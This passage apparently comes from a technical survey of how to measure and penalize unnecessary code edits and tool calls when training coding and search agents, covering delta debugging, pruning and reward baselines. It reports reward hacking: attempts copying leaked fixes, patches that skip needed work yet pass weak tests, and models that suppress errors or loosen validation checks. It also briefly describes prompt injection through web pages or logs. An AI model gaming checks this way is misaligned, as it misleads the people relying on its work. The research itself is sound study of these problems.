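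Here ddmin would find the smaller solution, because it also tries pieces alone. It can miss the smaller solution if the correction itself has two parts that only work together. With four pieces, if the first split puts those two parts, B and C, in different halves, every test fails and ddmin returns all four pieces.

A single pass through the pieces can also miss some that could be removed. Suppose a patch adds an unneeded helper function and a call to it. Removing the helper first breaks the call, so the helper stays. Once the call is removed, the helper could be removed too, but a single pass doesn't try it again. *WDD* describes tools that avoid this by repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed.

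### Delta Residue Attribution

Goel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ran the removal test on 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models. The models worked through GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. Of these attempts, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, mostly new features. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), has four steps:

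1. Replay the agent's edits on the original files, recording which step last wrote each line.
2. Split the final patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. A new or deleted file is one block.
3. Trace each block to the step that last changed it, and label what the agent was doing then, such as exploring, fixing or revising.
4. Undo each block separately and rerun the task's tests.

For a block *u*,

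*n*(*u*) = 1 if the tests fail without *u*, and 0 if they still pass

necessity = sum of *n*(*u*) over all blocks / number of blocks

A necessity of 1 means the patch is 1-minimal. A block counts as needed if undoing it leaves a program that doesn't parse. Goel and colleagues report code separately from tests and documentation because the SWE-bench grader resets the test files before each run, so undoing an agent's test edits cannot change the result.

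On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, mostly because of test files. The ratio is 1.09 without them and 0.86 for code alone. The agents' code was about as necessary as the developers', averaging 0.887 against 0.864 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.797 against 0.785 on DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Verified, eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

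These averages look high partly because many patches, including half of the developers', have only one block of code and so score 1 automatically. Among patches with at least two blocks, the developers average 0.729 and the agents about 0.75.

Goel and colleagues define "extra edits" as test edits that the grader ignores plus any other edits the tests don't need. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code and 26% tests. Many of the added tests were useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the task's own tests. On bug fixes like those in SWE-bench Verified, a penalty on total lines changed would mostly discourage tests, so it makes sense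 to count code separately, as with developers' commits.

Very little of the unneeded code is left over from debugging. The agent wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while exploring or testing a hypothesis, and wrote 83% of them while writing the fix. So cleaning up temporary scripts won't solve the problem, and training seems a more promising way to address it.

Models with similar success rates can leave different amounts of unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between success rate and necessity.

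The size of the pieces probably explains part of the apparent conflict between these results and the heavy over-editing that Zhu and colleagues found in single functions. If an agent rewrites a whole sixty-line function to correct one comparison, the rewrite can form a single block. Undoing that block brings back the bug, so all sixty lines count as needed. DRA can detect an unneeded block, but not unneeded lines inside a needed one. Smaller pieces would only partly solve this, because removing one line from the middle of a rewrite often leaves code that doesn't run.

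### A different check gives a different answer

Goel and colleagues found that 33% of the code blocks in the developers' own patches aren't needed to pass the task's tests. Some of these blocks are probably still necessary, because tests don't try every input, and code that handles the untested ones can be removed without causing a failure.

The researchers therefore built a stronger check. For each block that could be removed without failing the tests, they showed GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the effect of undoing the block, and it wrote short scripts that call the changed code. They ran these scripts on the full patch, the patch without the block and the developer's version. They reclassified the block as needed if the developer's version behaved like the full patch and unlike the patch without the block.

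The scripts ran on 3,559 of the agents' blocks. For 35.5% of them, the developer's version behaved like the full patch, so the agent had done something useful that no test covered. For 44.6%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, which suggests an unrequested change. Another 8.4% changed the program's behavior in a way that fitted neither description, and 11.5% made no difference in any script. Most of the code that isn't needed to pass the tests therefore still changes the program's behavior, so a reviewer can't safely skip it.

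With the stronger check, the share of code in the developers' patches found to be unneeded falls from 33% to about 5% when all blocks are pooled, and from 13.6% to 3.0% when averaged over patches. The reported drop from 33% to 3% is somewhat too large because it compares the pooled share under the weaker check with the average over patches under the stronger one.

The stronger check also reverses the comparison between agents and developers:

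| What counts as needed | Developers' necessity | Agents' necessity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without the block | 0.864 | 0.887 | +2.3 points |
| The tests fail, or the block changes behavior as the developer's patch does | 0.970 | 0.925 | −4.5 points |
| The tests fail, or the block changes behavior in any way | 0.970 | 0.978 | +0.8 points |

Among patches with at least two code blocks, the gap under the stronger check widens to −11.0 points. But this check favors developers by design. A developer's block always agrees with the developer's patch, so it counts as needed whenever it changes behavior, even if it belongs to an unrelated change in a tangled commit. An agent's block has to agree with someone else's patch. The last row removes this advantage, but it also counts every unrequested change in behavior as needed. I don't think we can tell from any of the three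 rows whether agents or developers write leaner code. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy, because the same standard applies to all of them.

Zeller and Hildebrandt had seen the same effect in debugging. They fed 1,000 random characters to nroff, a text formatter, and it crashed. Delta debugging reduced the input to 2 characters when any crash counted, but only to 60 when the program had to crash at the same point as before. They expected a stricter comparison always to leave more of the input, and a complete comparison of the program's behavior to leave almost all of it. An estimate of *N* from removal therefore always depends on the check, and a weak check makes it too low. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, only about half of the code in the developers' patches was needed to pass the tests.

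There is some evidence that the removal test correctly identifies unneeded code. Goel and colleagues looked for blocks of agents' code that lay outside every function the developer had changed. The removal test flagged 62% of these blocks as unneeded, while a block's size was no better than chance at predicting whether it lay outside those functions. But only 43% of all flagged blocks lay outside them, and no human reviewers have judged whether they would remove the other flagged blocks.

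### Pruning finished patches

Someone who uses an agent on a new problem doesn't have the task's hidden tests. Goel and colleagues tried several ways of removing unneeded code without those tests. In test-based pruning, a program undoes each block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests still pass. A stricter version also requires the project's existing tests to pass. In a self-audit, the model tries to justify each block of its finished patch and drops those it can't.

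In the table, precision is the share of removed code blocks that the stronger check also found unneeded, and recall is the share of all unneeded code blocks that the method removed.

| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
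| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Removing only what both pruning with both sets of tests and the self-audit reject | 2,344 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Test-based pruning found about twice as much of the unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved code whose behavior no available test exercised. Pruning also worked only for the minority of patches with a test command that the researchers could extract and rerun reliably.

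The 89.1% figure overstates how safe pruning is. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had a single code block, which the program never removes. Only the other 1,027 could break, and about a quarter of them did. That is too many for a tool that edits people's code unattended. A self-audit is a more reasonable default, though it leaves most of the excess in place.

Goel and colleagues also tried stopping each agent as soon as its own tests first passed. This barely changed the patches. Among those the agent had originally kept editing after that point, the number of code blocks fell by 2% and the average necessity rose from 0.700 to 0.710. Most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests first passed.

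### Pruned solutions as training references

Goel and colleagues recommend removing code that the tests don't need from successful attempts before using them for supervised fine-tuning. They didn't train a model this way, so their work doesn't show whether it would reduce over-editing or what drawbacks it would have.

Unlike a user, a trainer has access to the task tests. If the trainer removes one block at a time and reruns these tests after each removal, every pruned solution will still pass them. Testing each block once takes one run per block, which is manageable because the patches averaged 4.5 blocks on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE. The trainer has to do this only once for each reference solution, however many attempts the agent later makes.

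A pruned solution may pass the tests and still be incomplete. About a third of the agents' code blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests did something that the developer's patch also did. A model trained on solutions without this code may learn to write code that doesn't handle unusual inputs.

Using the pruned solution only to measure size doesn't avoid the problem, because an estimate of *N* that is too low favors attempts that skip untested work, as in the thirty-file migration. The error could be large. Of the 1,317 code blocks in the developers' patches, 883 were needed for the task tests and 1,246 for the stronger check, so an estimate based on the tests alone would be about 29% below one based on the stronger check. The true error is probably smaller, because the stronger check also counts developers' unrelated changes as needed.

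For ordinary code edits, I would use the pruned size as a lower estimate of *N* and the original size as an upper one, and penalize only what exceeds the upper estimate. A wide gap between the two would show that a task needs better tests before the trainer tightens the limit. The method still wouldn't work for refactors, because they are meant to leave behavior unchanged and so a removal test would discard most of their blocks.

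### Withholding tools instead of undoing edits

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply the removal test to the tools an agent may use. Their concern is security. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or log file that the agent reads, and an agent with fewer tools can do less harm if it follows them. They define the necessity of a tool *t* for a task as the drop in the chance of success when the agent doesn't have it:

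necessity of *t* = P(success with *S* and *t*) − P(success with *S* but without *t*)

Here *S* is the set of other tools available. Necessity is a difference between probabilities because an agent with the same tools may succeed in one run and fail in the next.

Each run starts afresh, so when a tool is withheld, the agent can look for another way to do the task. Withholding a tool therefore tests whether that agent needs it for the task. Undoing a block of a finished patch tests only whether that particular solution needs the block, because the rest of the patch stays the same. However, each test of a tool requires a full run of the agent.

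In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.05 without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 0.08 without the tool for creating issues. Removing the command line made no clear difference. The agent had used the command line to search the logs in 31% of its unrestricted runs, but when it was removed, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead. The command line would have seemed necessary from a count of past calls.

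Testing every subset of 47 tools would take over 100 trillion runs. PRISM trains a model to predict the chance of success from the task description and the set of available tools. Training penalizes the model for predicting that an extra tool lowers the chance of success. PRISM chooses test runs where the prediction is uncertain, where risky tools are available and where few tools remain, since the final tool sets will be small.

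Luo and colleagues allowed 512 runs for each of three benchmarks, AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu, which have 325 tasks and 160 tools between them. That is only three to seven runs per task, so the predictor has to learn mostly from similar tasks. They then compared its judgments of necessity with the results of further runs:

| Method | Accuracy with one or two tools removed | Accuracy with 20–40% of tools left | Test runs |
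|---|---|---|---|
| Counting past calls | 66.8% | 55.4% | 0 |
| Asking the model | 72.1% | 64.9% | 0 |
| Shapley sampling, which averages a tool's contribution over random sets | 83.5% | 75.3% | 6,144 |
| PRISM | 88.7% | 81.4% | 512 |

The full system groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a fixed set of tools. The average number of tools fell from 45.7 to 9.9, while the success rate fell from 79.4% to 78.2%. In 486 simulated attacks from AgentDojo, the share in which the agent carried out at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. The test runs matter, because the success rate dropped to 69.5% when the researchers replaced them with counts of past calls.

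If the footprint is measured in kinds of access, a trainer could treat such a tool set as the necessary footprint and penalize calls to anything outside it. Luo and colleagues restricted the agents but didn't train them. They used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated environments. A more capable agent can probably work around more missing tools, so a trainer would need to repeat the measurements with the agent being trained.

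### When either of two pieces is enough

Suppose an agent can find a customer's address with either of two tools, and succeeds 90% of the time if it has at least one of them. Withholding either tool alone leaves the success rate at 90%, so both have a necessity of zero, but an agent with neither always fails. A trainer who allowed only the tools that looked necessary when withheld one at a time would make the task impossible.

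The same thing happens in code when an agent fixes a crash twice, once inside a function and once where the program calls it. Undoing either fix leaves the other in place, so both look unneeded and the estimate of *N* is zero. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists unambiguity as a core assumption of delta debugging. This assumption rules out such cases by requiring that two separate sets of pieces are never each enough on their own.

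Such pairs seem to be rare in bug fixes. Goel and colleagues used the stronger check to test blocks one at a time, then removed all the unneeded ones together, and 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed that check. Such pairs may be more common among tools, which often overlap. PRISM's accuracy was lowest on ToolEmu, at 84.3%, where substitution between tools is most complex. But ToolEmu also has the most tools and the largest share of risky ones, so substitution may not be the only reason.

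One remedy is to leave each unneeded piece out before testing the next. Once the first address tool has been removed, withholding the second makes the agent fail, so the second stays. Another remedy is PRISM's predictor, which estimates success for whole sets of tools and can learn that a set with neither address tool will fail.

When two pieces of a solution do the same job, removing pieces one at a time deletes whichever is tested first and keeps the other. If one fix has two lines and its duplicate has twenty, testing the short one first leaves an estimate of twenty lines. Testing the largest pieces first avoids this particular mistake. The order also matters for a list of permitted tools, even when two tools are equally good, because an agent that picks the one missing from the list would lose reward for a reasonable choice.

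## Can the smallest successful attempt serve as the baseline?

Removing pieces from a solution doesn't change its approach. If an agent fixes a bug by rewriting a module when a one-line fix would do, pruning the rewrite won't produce the one-line fix, but running the agent several times might. The trainer keeps the attempts that pass the success check, takes the smallest as an estimate of *N*, and scores the others by how far they exceed it.

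Using the smallest successful attempt as the baseline requires no human solution and adds little computation to group-relative training, where the agent already makes several attempts at each task. Because the agent makes these attempts with its own tools, the estimate can also include work that a human patch doesn't record, such as reading files and running tests.

### Scoring attempts against the fewest tool calls

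Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, introduced a version called Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO). They trained models to answer questions with a search engine and to solve mathematics problems by running code. They assume that for each question there is a smallest number of tool calls with which a given model can reach the right answer. OTC-GRPO, the variant for group-relative training, estimates that number as *n*, the fewest calls in any correct attempt. If *n* is above zero, an attempt with *m* calls gets

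reward = correctness × sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*))

where correctness is 1 or 0. The sine is 1 when *m* equals *n* and falls as *m* grows. In a group of five attempts, it works out like this:

| Tool calls | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 9 | Yes | 0.71 |

Here *n* is 3, because the attempt with two calls got the answer wrong. If a correct attempt made no calls, *n* is 0 and the sine formula no longer works. A correct attempt without calls then gets a reward of 1, and one with *m* calls gets cos(π*m* / (2*m* + *c*)), where *c* is the maximum number of calls allowed. With a limit of four calls, the reward is 0.87 for one call and 0.50 for four.

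Wang and colleagues multiply the two terms because adding them failed. With a sum, the model could raise its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

In search experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, OTC-GRPO cut the average number of searches from 1.70 to 0.99 on one set of questions and from 2.11 to 1.01 on another. Accuracy rose slightly on both. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, a model of the same size made about a third as many calls with OTC-GRPO. Its accuracy was unchanged on one set and fell from 26.7% to 23.3% on the other, a difference of one problem out of 30.

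The paper's headline figure, a 68.3% reduction in calls, comes from a different variant, trained with an older algorithm, PPO. PPO makes only one attempt per question at each step, so this variant penalizes calls without comparing them with a minimum. Accuracy barely changed, at 44.6% compared with 44.9%. When every question needs only a few calls, a plain penalty on correct attempts may therefore work about as well as one with a baseline.

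### Remembered minimums and percentiles

The smallest successful attempt in one group may be much larger than the smallest the agent can produce. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the lowest count from all passes through the training data so far, which made training more stable.

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also use a remembered minimum for a model that answers questions by searching. Half of the reward is for accuracy, and the other half is for efficiency:

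efficiency = exp(−0.75 × max(0, *m* − *n*)), if the answer is good enough
efficiency = 0, otherwise

One search more than the minimum cuts this term from 1 to 0.47, and two extra searches cut it to 0.22. The full method also gives the model written advice drawn from its past attempts, along with an example of a good attempt. It made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an earlier method with similar accuracy.

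The ablations separate the effect of the reward from that of the advice. With ordinary group-relative training, the model made 2.16 searches per question and scored 51.3 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Adding only the efficiency reward cut the searches to 1.03 but lowered the score to 49.3. Adding the advice and the example as well brought the searches to 1.62 and the score to 54.1. The minimum-based reward alone therefore seems to have discouraged some searches that the model needed.

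*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the OTC-GRPO formula to models that check scientific claims against figures and tables. The models can call tools that pick out a table row or column, turn a chart into text, or zoom in on part of an image. Adding the formula to the reward cut the average number of tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74, and accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points on one benchmark and 5.1 on the other.

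Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more cautious version, which the company used to train a model with a trillion parameters. Its reference is a percentile of the lengths of the successful attempts, measured in generated tokens. If the reference length is *L*, a successful attempt of length *l* loses

*X* × [clip((*l*/*L* − 1 − δ) / (*s* − δ), 0, 1)]^γ

*X* is the largest possible deduction, δ is the tolerated excess, *s* is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and γ controls how steeply it rises. "Clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose *L* is 10,000 tokens, *X* is 0.2, δ is 10%, *s* is 100% and γ is 1. An attempt of 11,000 tokens or fewer loses nothing, one of 15,000 loses 0.09, and one of 20,000 or more loses 0.2. The deduction applies only when the share of successful attempts in the group exceeds a threshold, so the model can still explore on hard tasks.

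| Source | Unit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Searches or code runs | Fewest in any correct attempt so far |
| Lan and colleagues | Searches | Fewest in any correct attempt so far |
| Zhou and colleagues | Calls to image tools | Fewest in any correct attempt in the group |
| Xiaomi | Generated tokens | A percentile of the group's successes |

These results show that models learn to use less of whatever the trainer counts. None of these units measures what an agent does to its environment, so the results don't show that a model trained this way would leave unrelated files alone.

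Xiaomi handles code changes separately, using the method of Dong and colleagues. A grading model compares all attempts in a group and ranks the passing patches. Its criteria include whether a patch makes only the necessary changes and whether it has unintended effects outside the task. Training then moves some of the advantage from the worse patches to the better ones. Suppose three of four attempts pass, so each has an advantage of +0.25, and the grader gives one of them half weight. The two better patches rise to +0.30 and the weaker one drops to +0.15, so the total stays the same. In audits, models trained without the grader increasingly added speculative compatibility code, suppressed errors and loosened validation checks. Models trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request.

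### When subtracting a baseline changes nothing

Subtracting the group's average reward cancels anything that all the rewards share, as it did when every attempt at the thirty-file migration succeeded. Let *R* be an attempt's reward for success, *F* its footprint, λ the penalty per unit and *b* any baseline. Then

reward = *R* − λ(*F* − *b*)
group average = average *R* − λ(average *F* − *b*)
advantage = (*R* − average *R*) − λ(*F* − average *F*)

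The baseline has dropped out. It makes no difference whether *b* came from a person, a pruned patch or the smallest attempt. Consider four successful attempts with footprints of 3, 4, 4 and 9, and a penalty of 0.1 per unit:

| How the reward treats the footprint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize all of it | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Penalize what exceeds 3 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
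| Penalize what exceeds 4, with a floor of zero | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| OTC-GRPO formula | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.21 |

The first two rows of advantages are identical. A baseline can still matter in three ways.

If excess has a floor of zero and the baseline is 4, the attempt with a footprint of 3 gains nothing over those with 4. When the baseline is the smallest success, the floor never affects a successful attempt, because no success lies below the baseline, but it can affect failures. In the thirty-file migration, the attempts that gave up changed no files, and the floor kept their excess at zero. Without the floor, each would have received 1.5 for the thirty files it did not change, and giving up would still have scored 0.5 higher than a clean migration.

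The OTC-GRPO formula depends on the ratio of *m* to *n*, so the same surplus counts for less in a larger task. Applied to files, it would give 0.71 to a two-file fix with four stray files, but 0.995 to a thirty-file migration with four stray files. The efficiency term of Lan and colleagues depends on the difference instead and would fall to 0.05 in both cases. For broad-scope tasks, a ratio barely penalizes small oversteps, while a difference requires an estimate that is accurate to within a file or two.

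Suppose one of the attempts with a footprint of 4 fails and gets a reward of 0, and the penalty applies only to the three successes. Without a baseline, the successes get 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The success with the largest footprint has a reward only slightly higher than the failure's, and its advantage is −0.25. Subtracting 3 from each footprint raises the successes' rewards to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. The advantage of the largest success is still negative, at −0.175, but it is now much higher than the failure's advantage of −0.575.

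Many trainers also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) points out that this can greatly magnify small differences when every attempt succeeds. Suppose seven of eight successful attempts change ten files and the eighth changes eleven. The eighth then has an advantage of about −2.6, whether the penalty per file is 0.05 or 0.0005. The only failed attempt in a group of eight would get the same advantage. It's reasonable to discourage the extra file, but not as strongly as a failed task.

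Fang and Sun calculate separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency, and limit the efficiency advantage. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 0.83 tool calls per problem to 0.02 on grade-school mathematics, while its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On problems from a much harder competition, the calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45. Their method uses no baseline and penalizes every call except on the hardest tasks. This again suggests that how a penalty enters the advantage can matter more than which baseline the trainer subtracts.

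### Finding a lean solution without rewarding a false one

If each attempt independently has probability *p* of being a certain kind, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is of that kind is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose an agent finds a lean, correct solution in 5% of attempts. In another 2%, it produces a false success, which skips needed work but still passes the check.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one lean solution | Chance of at least one false success |
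|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 15% |
| 16 | 56% | 28% |
| 32 | 81% | 48% |
| 64 | 96% | 73% |

The trainer will usually miss the lean solution in eight attempts and overestimate *N*. Raising the number of attempts to 64 will almost certainly find it, but will probably also produce a false success that is even smaller.

Suppose the task needs changes to ten files, most attempts change fourteen, and a false success changes five. With the correct *n* of 10, the OTC-GRPO formula gives the ten-file solution 1.0. If the false success lowers *n* to 5, the ten-file solution drops to 0.87 and the false success gets 1.0, so training rewards the agent most for leaving work undone.

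A false-success rate of 2% is realistic. In Xiaomi's training, the grader confirmed fewer than 2% of attempts as reward hacking. These attempts used outside or leaked answers, for example by installing a newer release of the software and copying its fix. The figure doesn't include incomplete patches that pass weak tests, so the total false-success rate could be higher.

For questions, a lucky guess has the same effect as a false success. Zhou and colleagues use claims that are either supported or refuted, so a model that guesses without looking at the evidence will be right about half the time. One such guess sets *n* to zero for the whole group. Accuracy still rose in their experiments, so the problem was not severe there.

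Remembering the minimum makes these errors permanent, because the baseline can fall but never rise. Lan and colleagues make 12 attempts at each question in each of 10 passes through the data, which gives 120 attempts per question. If 2% of attempts were false successes throughout, each question would have a 91% chance of at least one.

A percentile is much less sensitive to rare attempts than the minimum is. Suppose that among 64 successes, one false success changes five files, three lean solutions change ten and the other sixty change fourteen. The minimum is five, but the 25th percentile is fourteen. With a floor at fourteen, neither the false success nor the lean solutions gain anything from being smaller, and the sixty ordinary attempts lose nothing for their four unnecessary files. A lower percentile would put the floor at ten, but only because the lean solutions happen to outnumber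 the false success, which a trainer wouldn't know. A percentile is also unreliable when there are few successes, which is another reason to require a minimum pass rate.

A better remedy may be to check the smallest successes more closely, since only a few attempts in each group can set the minimum. The trainer could run extra tests on them or have a grading model inspect them. Xiaomi's grader similarly sets the reward for outside or leaked answers to zero before training recalculates the group's average.

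Larger groups seem to help in practice. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) describes raising the group size to 32 to get closer to the fewest calls a correct answer needs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 2.77 calls, compared with 6.83 when trained with a reward for correct answers alone, and its accuracy was similar. Because the reward also differed, this comparison doesn't show how much the larger group contributed. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) gives more direct evidence, though about the length of a model's reasoning. Training on only the shortest six of eight responses didn't make responses shorter. The share of responses kept mattered most, and a larger sample was more likely to contain a good short one.

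### PRepair: comparing the size of edits

*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a group comparison to code changes. It defines a repair's edit cost as the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. Training models on correctness alone made repairs more accurate but raised the edit cost above 0.6, because the models learned to rewrite most of a program until something passed.

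The PRepair method starts by having the model plant bugs in correct programs. It generates 32 buggy versions of each program, keeps four that differ as much as possible, and discards any that still pass the tests. This produced about 10,000 training examples in Python and 11,000 in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits.

The model then makes eight repairs of each buggy program. If the share of correct repairs in the group reaches a threshold, each correct repair gets

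reward = 1 − β × sigmoid((edit cost − average) / standard deviation)

Incorrect repairs score 0. The average and standard deviation cover only the correct repairs, and the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the share of correct repairs is below the threshold, every correct repair scores 1. With a threshold of 0.8, at least seven of the eight repairs must be correct before size affects the score.

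With β at 0.05, four correct repairs of the same program that change 3, 4, 4 and 9 lines score 0.985, 0.980, 0.980 and 0.958. Even the smallest correct repair keeps some penalty because each repair is compared with the group's average. By itself this does little harm. When every repair is correct, the shared part of the penalty cancels. Otherwise, the penalty is at most 0.05, which is too small to make a failed repair score higher than a correct one.

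More importantly, the reward has no threshold below which a repair counts as small enough. Because the formula divides by the spread, a group with repairs of 30 and 31 lines gets the same rewards as one with repairs of 30 and 60. Ke and colleagues also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so when every repair is correct, β cancels as well. This probably helps explain why a maximum penalty of 0.05 had such a large effect.

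To evaluate the repairs, they introduce a measure called fix_*p*@*k*. A repair counts if it passes all the tests and its edit cost is at most *p* times that of the reference fix. The measure is the chance that at least one of *k* repairs counts. Ke and colleagues estimate it from 20 repairs per program:

fix_*p*@*k* = 1 − C(20 − *c*, *k*) / C(20, *k*)

Here *c* is the number of the 20 repairs that count, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 15 repairs pass but only six of them are as small as the reference fix, Pass@1 is 75%, fix_1@1 is 30% and fix_1@5 is 87%. Training does not use the reference fix.

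The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Training | Python: pass | Python: pass within the reference's edit cost | Verilog: pass | Verilog: pass within the reference's edit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, but the prompt requests minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

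On Verilog, the model trained only for correctness and the PRepair model are almost equally accurate, but only one in eight of the first model's working repairs is as small as the reference, compared with 99% of PRepair's. Doubling the allowed edit size raises the correctness-only model's share to 23.9%.

In one Python task, a function should round halves away from zero but rounds them toward zero because two calls are the wrong way around. The model trained with PRepair swapped the calls, while the model trained on correctness alone rewrote the function and introduced new errors, including for negative halves.

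The smaller repairs also carried over between languages. When Ke and colleagues trained on Python and tested on Verilog, correctness-only training lowered the pass rate from 57.1% to 48.8%, while PRepair kept it stable and made the repairs smaller.

The accuracy threshold mattered less than the size of the penalty, β. With β at 0.05, removing the threshold lowered Python's pass rate only from 91.2% to 90.7%. Keeping the threshold but raising β to 0.25 lowered it to 88.8%. PRepair also made the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model's repairs less varied than correctness-only training did. On Python, the chance that at least one of ten repairs passed was 81.1% with PRepair and 88.4% with correctness-only training.

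Zhu and colleagues' reward required a known fix for every training program. PRepair's results suggest that comparing correct repairs with each other can be enough when the bug is small and local. But both studies used mostly planted bugs in short programs. PRepair hasn't shown that the comparison works for changes across a whole project, where all eight attempts could easily share the same unnecessary edits.

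### A target that moves

As training makes attempts smaller, the smallest success shrinks too. Suppose the smallest successful attempt at a question used to take six calls and now takes three. A six-call attempt that used to get the full OTC-GRPO reward now gets 0.87. *ShorterBetter* (2025), which uses the shortest correct response as the target for a model's reasoning, lists this automatic updating as an advantage because the target follows what the model can do.

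Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *CARE-PO*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with OTC-PO to answer questions using web search and other tools. At first, the 27-billion-parameter model's average on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, fell from 10.7 tool calls to 5.6, while its success rate stayed at about 52%. But after 300 training steps, the same model almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, it again ended up making no calls, and its success rate in training also fell. The 9-billion and 4-billion-parameter models didn't collapse.

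A model that has stopped making search calls has trouble recovering. If no attempt in a group makes a call, the group provides no evidence that a search would have helped. If some of those attempts succeed from memory or by luck, training reinforces answering without a search.

The moving baseline may not be the only cause of the collapse. As the cancellation shows, a penalty without a floor keeps pushing toward fewer calls even with a fixed baseline. Ye and colleagues' own method, which fixes a budget for each task before training, didn't collapse. But it also lowers the reward for attempts that gather too little evidence and adds a known successful attempt to every group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. The 27-billion-parameter runs also used a higher learning rate than the smaller ones.

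Too much pressure to reduce calls can lower the success rate well before a collapse. On one set of questions outside the training data, OTC-PO cut the 4-billion-parameter model's calls from 3.1 to 1.5, and the model's success rate fell from 66% to 52%.

This danger is probably smaller for edits than for tool calls. A model can answer some questions without searching, but it can't fix a failing test without changing anything, so the minimum for edits can't reach zero. It can still fall below *N* if the tests are weak. An agent can sometimes pass without reading files or running tests, so the minimum for those actions can reach zero. For them, a trainer could sample many attempts before training, check the smallest successful ones closely, and keep the result as a fixed allowance.

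## How do budgets fixed before training work?

A trainer can set a budget for each task before training and reduce the agent's reward when it exceeds that budget. Unlike a minimum taken from the agent's own attempts, this budget doesn't shrink during training, and the trainer has time to check it. But a person or a model has to work out a budget for every task, and any mistake lasts throughout training.

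### Counting the calls in a known solution

The simplest budget is the number of tool calls in a known solution, plus some slack. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) used such budgets to train four small models to work with 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a shop, which offer 343 tools in total. A teacher model generated the training tasks by working through conversations and calling the tools, and its calls became the reference solutions. A program replayed each conversation on a freshly reset service and discarded the conversation if more than 30% of the calls failed. This check shows that most of the calls run, but not that the task needs them, so the count can be higher than *N*.

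Part of the reward in this training is for coverage, the share of the reference calls that the agent reproduces in a workable order. Coverage alone encourages an agent to make as many calls as possible, since each one might match something. To counter this, Abdelaziz and colleagues add a penalty:

penalty = −α × max(0, *n* − *B*) / *B*
*B* = *r* + ⌈β*r*⌉

Here *n* is the agent's number of calls, *r* is the number in the reference solution, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. α and β are 0.5. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so an agent that makes nine calls gets a penalty of −0.5 × 3/6 = −0.25. This term has a weight of 0.15 in the full reward, so the three extra calls lower the reward by about 0.04, out of a maximum of 1.3.

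An agent gets no bonus for staying below the budget. Leaving out reference calls reduces its coverage, which has a much larger weight. The formula is therefore a true excess penalty, with *B* as a deliberately high estimate of *N*.

As with the OTC-GRPO formula, the penalty for the same excess is smaller on a larger task. It is 0.0125 for one call over a budget of six and 0.0025 for one call over a budget of 30.

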